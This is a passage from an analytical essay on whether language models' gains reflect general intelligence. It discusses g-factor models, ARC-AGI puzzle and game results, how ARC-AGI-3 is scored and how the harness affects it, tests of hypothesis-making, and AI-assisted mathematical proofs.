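Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson never offered his model as an account of how the mind works, and that the model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. The objection has some merit, since the sum of a person's levels in all 1,000 skills correlates at about 0.71 with every test and so predicts scores much as g does. But the sum only summarises the skills and doesn't produce them. A person could raise it only by improving particular skills, whereas on the threshold view a single mechanism would raise all the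 scores together.

Another reason models improve in every field at once is that larger models usually get more compute and more data in every subject, and newer models benefit from improvements in training. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the comprehension factor in one earlier study had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

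Krakauer tried to remove part of this effect by comparing each model's scores with those expected from its release date. The general factor then accounted for 77 per cent of the variance instead of 90. But release dates are a weak control for size, since companies often release large and small models in the same month. The remaining factor may still mostly reflect size.

Krakauer also suggests that the factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The second figure comes from four models, which he accepts are too few to confirm a change.

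He also finds signs of trade-offs, because most of the correlations between the five benchmarks turn negative once the general factor is removed, and their average is −0.24. But removing the factor would produce this by itself. When five scores have nearly equal weight, as they do here, subtracting what they have in common leaves each model with five remainders that must add up to about zero. If one remainder is high, the others must be low overall, so the correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

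The training experiments are more informative than these correlations. In Thomson's model, practice that improved all the skills behind one test by the same amount would raise a second test's score by half as much, because the tests share half their skills. Krakauer's benchmarks correlate at 0.82 on average, so if shared skills fully explained this, about four fifths of a gain should carry over. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score by 26 points and the medicine score by less than 3. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and Krakauer's benchmarks don't include that medical test, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that models' scores rise together largely because developers improve many things at once.

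## Results on problems designed to be unfamiliar

Developers can train a model on any of the subjects in those experiments. In 2019 Chollet published a test that he hoped nobody could prepare for. Its first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, usually three, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid shows several rectangles, one of which has a hole in it, and the second shows that rectangle alone with the hole filled in red. The solver has two tries to get every cell right in a grid of up to 30 rows and 30 columns.

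Each puzzle has its own rule and requires only ideas that children typically have by the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, keeps two sets of puzzles secret. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, so those puzzles are sent to the companies' servers and could leak from there. It keeps the private set for the final scoring of its competitions. A model that solves a puzzle that has stayed secret can't be recalling the answer.

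### The jump of December 2024

Language models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles rose only from 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7 per cent on 100 semi-private puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

Chollet called this a step-function increase and argued that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 there. In his view, older models store millions of small programs learned from text. A prompt retrieves one of them, and the model fails if none fits. He thought o3 could combine these programs into a new one, and speculated that it did so by searching through possible chains of thought. Ruthenis's tree of modules is similar to Chollet's account of older models, but Chollet believed a model had now got beyond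 that stage.

A few weeks later he made a more modest claim. In a post reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but indicates rather little about how intelligent a system is. On this reading, there is a threshold at zero, and everything above it is a matter of degree.

There are reasons to doubt that o3 had crossed even that line so suddenly. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this practice. o3 also produced 6 samples per puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher. If a system submits its most common answer, extra samples help when the right answer recurs and the wrong ones vary. For example, if each sample has a 30 per cent chance of being right, the right answer has only a 58 per cent chance of appearing at least twice among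 six samples, but would appear about 300 times among 1,024.

The extra samples cut the share of unsolved puzzles from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent and raised the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. An ability that improves with more spending looks like a matter of degree. But sampling alone can't explain the lower score, 75.7 per cent solved with six samples. If GPT-4o had a 5 per cent chance of solving each puzzle on each sample, six samples would include a right answer only 26 per cent of the time.

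Other models scored in between. On the public evaluation puzzles, where models tend to score higher, GPT-4o got 9 per cent and OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1-preview got 21.2, according to *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not one of the new reasoning models, got 21. So the rise was steep, but its first part didn't depend on the change in training that Chollet considered decisive.

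Systems that can do little else have also done well on these puzzles. By the time of o3's result, a large ensemble of competition entries could score 81 per cent on the private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with 7 million parameters that scored 45 per cent, and one with only 76,000 that scored 20 per cent after training only on the puzzle it was solving. A high score alone therefore does not show that a system is general. o3's score was more impressive because o3 could also write programs and solve mathematics problems.

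### What a secret puzzle can't guard against

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. Its puzzles usually combine two or more rules, and the designers removed the kinds that a program could solve by brute force. Chollet expected o3 to score under 30 per cent on it. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4 per cent for that model, and OpenAI reports 95 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

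It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3, they gave it the grids as numbers and never mentioned colours. In its working, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the correct colour code for ARC puzzles. ARC puzzles must therefore have been well represented in its training data, but Chollet and colleagues couldn't determine whether this was deliberate or how much it raised the scores. They argue that a secret test set offers less protection if its puzzles are very similar to public ones, because a model can learn the type without seeing the specific puzzles.

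Human designers can supply the missing knowledge directly. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that has no neural network and uses built-in knowledge of shapes and patterns to guide its search for short rules. The program solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

### Games without instructions

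ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. In the game cd82, one action turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player must discover that the goal is to copy a picture in the top left corner by turning the container the right way before each dip. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine or extend what the player has learned.

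When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the highest score by a leading model was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why they scored so low.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but couldn't work out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one action turned the container, and by its sixth that another used the paint, but it never connected the two. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played one about combining keys as if it were Breakout. A model could also win a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that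 clicking teleported its character. It kept this assumption in the second level, where it got stuck.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, as Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard harness. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change", the phrase it had used for o3.

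The written reasoning also changed. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" in a plan for moving coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added programs for fighting and for avoiding moving patrols. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what happened.

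Astra turned its observations into rules and used them to plan, which looks like what the spring models lacked. The shorthand is weaker evidence than the plans. The standard harness keeps only the notes that a model selects to carry forward, so any model that had learned to use that space well would write tersely.

### How much of the jump comes from the scoring

The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical person needs and a is the number the model used. If people need 20 actions, a model that uses 40 gets 25 per cent of the credit, and one that uses 100 gets 4 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test's technical report, takes h from the upper median of the human players and caps a level's score at 115 per cent. At the launch, The Decoder described a stricter standard, the second-best of ten players, but the choice between them makes little difference to scores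 below 1 per cent.

Squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions can make the score rise sharply even when a model improves steadily. A model that finishes every level but needs ten times as many actions as people would score 1 per cent. Each time it halved its actions, its score would quadruple, to 4, 16 and then 64 per cent.

ARC Prize's observations suggest that this was not the main cause, though. It found that performance was closer to all or nothing, with models that understand a game playing it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to solve games long before they could solve them efficiently. With OpenAI's own harness settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. There may therefore be a separate threshold for understanding each game.

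The order of the levels probably matters more. A model that fails at the second level never reaches the third, and later levels count for more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes triangular weights in the associated competition, so the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, an average of about seven per game. The table shows what a model would score in a seven-level game if it played as efficiently as people and had the same chance of completing each level it reached.

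| Chance of completing each level, per cent (invented) | Resulting score, per cent | Official score of similar size, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | Claude Opus 4.7: 0.18 |
| 25 | 1.6 | Claude Opus 4.8: 1.5 |
| 50 | 6.9 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8 |
| 75 | 27 | Claude Opus 5: 30.2 |
| 90 | 60 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7 |

The invented chances are derived from the official scores, so the match is no evidence that the real models improved in these steps. It does show that the official scores could arise without a sudden change. Between Sol and Astra, the score rises eightfold while the invented chance of completing a level rises from about half to nine in ten. Even so, going from 5 to 90 per cent in about five months would be remarkably fast.

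Human scores are also lower than the slogan "humans can solve 100 per cent" suggests. The slogan means only that at least two people have beaten each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but a typical person who gives up on a few games would lose a lot of credit under these rules.

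### How much comes from the harness

OpenAI found Sol's low score puzzling and investigated. The harness had been deleting Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves too. OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

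Astra gained even more from keeping its reasoning. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, per cent | OpenAI's settings, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Extra effort barely improved Astra's results when its memory was intact. In the standard harness, it may have spent much of that effort redoing earlier work. Oddly, low effort did worse there than none, but each setting was run only once, so the results could be misleading.

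OpenAI's settings seem closer to the conditions of the human testers, since people remember what they have tried. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for this test, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. This distinction is reasonable because, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had built a special harness and 0 on an unfamiliar one.

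TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from a different harness. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol in the standard harness. With memory, it scored about 62 points higher, though Sol played the public games and Astra the semi-private ones. The harness therefore doesn't explain why Astra beat Sol. But it may have made the whole year's progress look more sudden, because the spring models might have scored well above 1 per cent if they had been able to remember their own reasoning.

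*Transforming Integer Grids*, a paper from November, argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. The models receive each picture as a grid of 4,096 numbers, and recognizing an object such as a bucket in those numbers takes some skill. The foundation had concluded the opposite from the Duke test, since Opus 4.6 could evidently read the game it did well on. But a harness built for one game can also supply hints about what to look for. If perception is the bottleneck, some of the jump reflects better reading of grids rather than better reasoning.

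### Whether the improvement reached other fields

Opus 5 was the first of these models that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and roughly tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what training data Anthropic used.

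For Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives enough results to compare its gains across subjects. The table adds ARC Prize's figures for ARC-AGI-3.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, per cent | GPT-6 Astra, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (standard harness) | 7.8 | 62.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 63.4 |
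| DeepSWE (software) | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9 | 60.3 |

If Astra had gained a general capability that Sol lacked, the last three rows are hard to explain, because there was plenty of room for improvement in all of them. TNW adds that Astra got worse at banking support and at reasoning over long texts in independent tests by Artificial Analysis. But the gains weren't confined to games either, since the score on science tasks nearly tripled. Perhaps the tests that rose most require long stretches of independent work, and Astra had become better at that. (OpenAI changed several published figures after the launch, so small differences mean little.)

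ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence. The rules and goals of ARC Prize's games are fixed, which is seldom true outside a game.

### Failures that went away

In June 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, gave three examples of problems that a general reasoner should be able to solve but language models could not: ARC puzzles, scheduling, and rearranging stacks of coloured blocks. The block problems come in an ordinary version and a disguised one, which replaces words such as "stack" with unrelated words without changing the logic. The disguised version guards against recall, because no worked example on the web uses the substituted words.

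Four months later, eggsyntax considered all three examples much weaker. A commenter had pointed out that the scheduling study was full of errors, and scores on ARC had risen. The most striking change was in the block problems. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam and colleagues found that earlier models solved at most 63 per cent of the ordinary problems and 4 per cent of the disguised ones, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 and 52.8 per cent.

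For eggsyntax, the rise from almost nothing to over half was strong evidence that language models can reason generally. But a gap of 45 points remained, and a system whose steps didn't depend on subject matter should do about as well with either set of words. The disguise probably caused some of the gap, since it produced sentences in which one object can "feast" another. Eggsyntax thought a human would hardly be able to follow the disguise's most scrambled form.

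In the same update, eggsyntax gave a 20 per cent chance that language models alone would reach 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 before systems that combine them with other tools did. Six weeks later, o3 scored 87.5 per cent, but at a cost that broke the competition's rules.

In the discussion below the update, eggsyntax proposed that general reasoning consists of performing several types of inference in any field, almost without error, and using them to build a consistent picture of the subject. A commenter replied that people make many errors and manage with inconsistent pictures. eggsyntax accepted that these criteria partly define a scale rather than a threshold.

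### Guessing the rule behind a list

In January 2025, eggsyntax and a co-author tested hypothesis-making directly in *Numberwang*. They showed a model three lists of numbers that followed a hidden rule. In each of up to 19 rounds, the model proposed five new lists, learned which of them followed the rule, and revised its guess.

One set of examples contained the lists 3, 3, 6, 9, 9, 18; 7, 7, 14, 21; and 4, 4, 8. The rule is that each number repeats the one before it or is the sum of the two before it. A solver could easily guess instead that every number must be a multiple of the first. Testing 5, 5, 10 would get a yes, but that list fits both rules, so the solver still wouldn't know which is right. Testing 5, 5, 20 would get a no, showing that the guess is wrong.

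Eleven models each tried to find ten rules. On average they found 11 per cent of them, and four models found none. The best, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, found four, and o1-preview found three. The models mostly looked for confirmation of their guesses, although the instructions warned them about this. When a test contradicted a guess, they sometimes added a special case instead of giving the guess up. People do this too. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, on which this one was based, only about a fifth of the subjects found the easiest of these rules, though Wason had chosen an example that would mislead them.

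This was a small pilot, and in about a quarter of cases the models failed because they didn't format their answers correctly. Some of the rules had certainly appeared in training data, and the models did better than expected on one that resembles a famous number sequence.

The authors planned a larger experiment that would avoid this problem. A program would generate a small world in which, for example, "splorficating" a "zorple" doubles its "zibblosity", and the model would have to discover such laws by experiment. In August 2026 the series page, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, still listed the full results as forthcoming. According to its summary, models can do this kind of research, but unreliably. eggsyntax now regards the question as settled and sees no fundamental limit in the design of language models. Until the data are public, the hidden-rule games of Battleday and colleagues are a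 better guide. Opus 5 won most of them, so newer models can form and test hypotheses in at least some unfamiliar settings.

### New proofs

Unsolved problems in research mathematics are unfamiliar in a different way, because their answers cannot have leaked. OpenAI reports two results on prime numbers that GPT-6 Astra helped to prove. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped to lower it to 186. The other result, on unusually large gaps between primes, improves a term that had gone unchanged for over 80 years.

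The number 186 is a clue to how the first proof works. The established method takes a pattern such as 0, 2, 6 and adds it to one number after another, giving 5, 7, 11 and later 11, 13, 17. (The pattern 0, 2, 4 doesn't work, because one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3.) If the pattern has enough members, the method can prove that infinitely many of these sets contain at least two primes, which can be no further apart than the width of the pattern. The narrowest usable pattern has a width of 246 with 50 members, 240 with 49, and 186 with 40. So Astra probably helped to make a known method work with 40 members instead of 49. That is a substantial advance on a problem that specialists had studied closely, but apparently within a framework that its training data described in detail.

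The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude would be a much bigger achievement. Independent checking programs accepted it, confirming that every line follows from earlier lines and the definitions. People still have to confirm that the statement being proved is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short, however long the proof. This is stronger public evidence of correctness than OpenAI has provided for the prime gaps, where it published the proofs with its own verification materials. But these checks don't show whether an idea is new, or whether it came from Alpöge or Claude.

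Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI could reliably automate a field if the training data covered it well and something could check the answers. Mathematics meets both conditions better than almost any other subject. Chollet's group also wrote that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation were science fiction. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would contradict this if it needed a new paradigm, but would fit their account if it combined known techniques in a new way. Most human proofs also do this, and Arora and Goyal's calculation shows how many combinations even a modest set of skills allows.

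A very hard problem can be closer to a model's training data than an easy one, as in Bhatia's experiment with the 15 puzzle. In July, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks open since the 1970s. The same model, with its memory restored, scored 38.3 per cent on ARC Prize's public games, 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.
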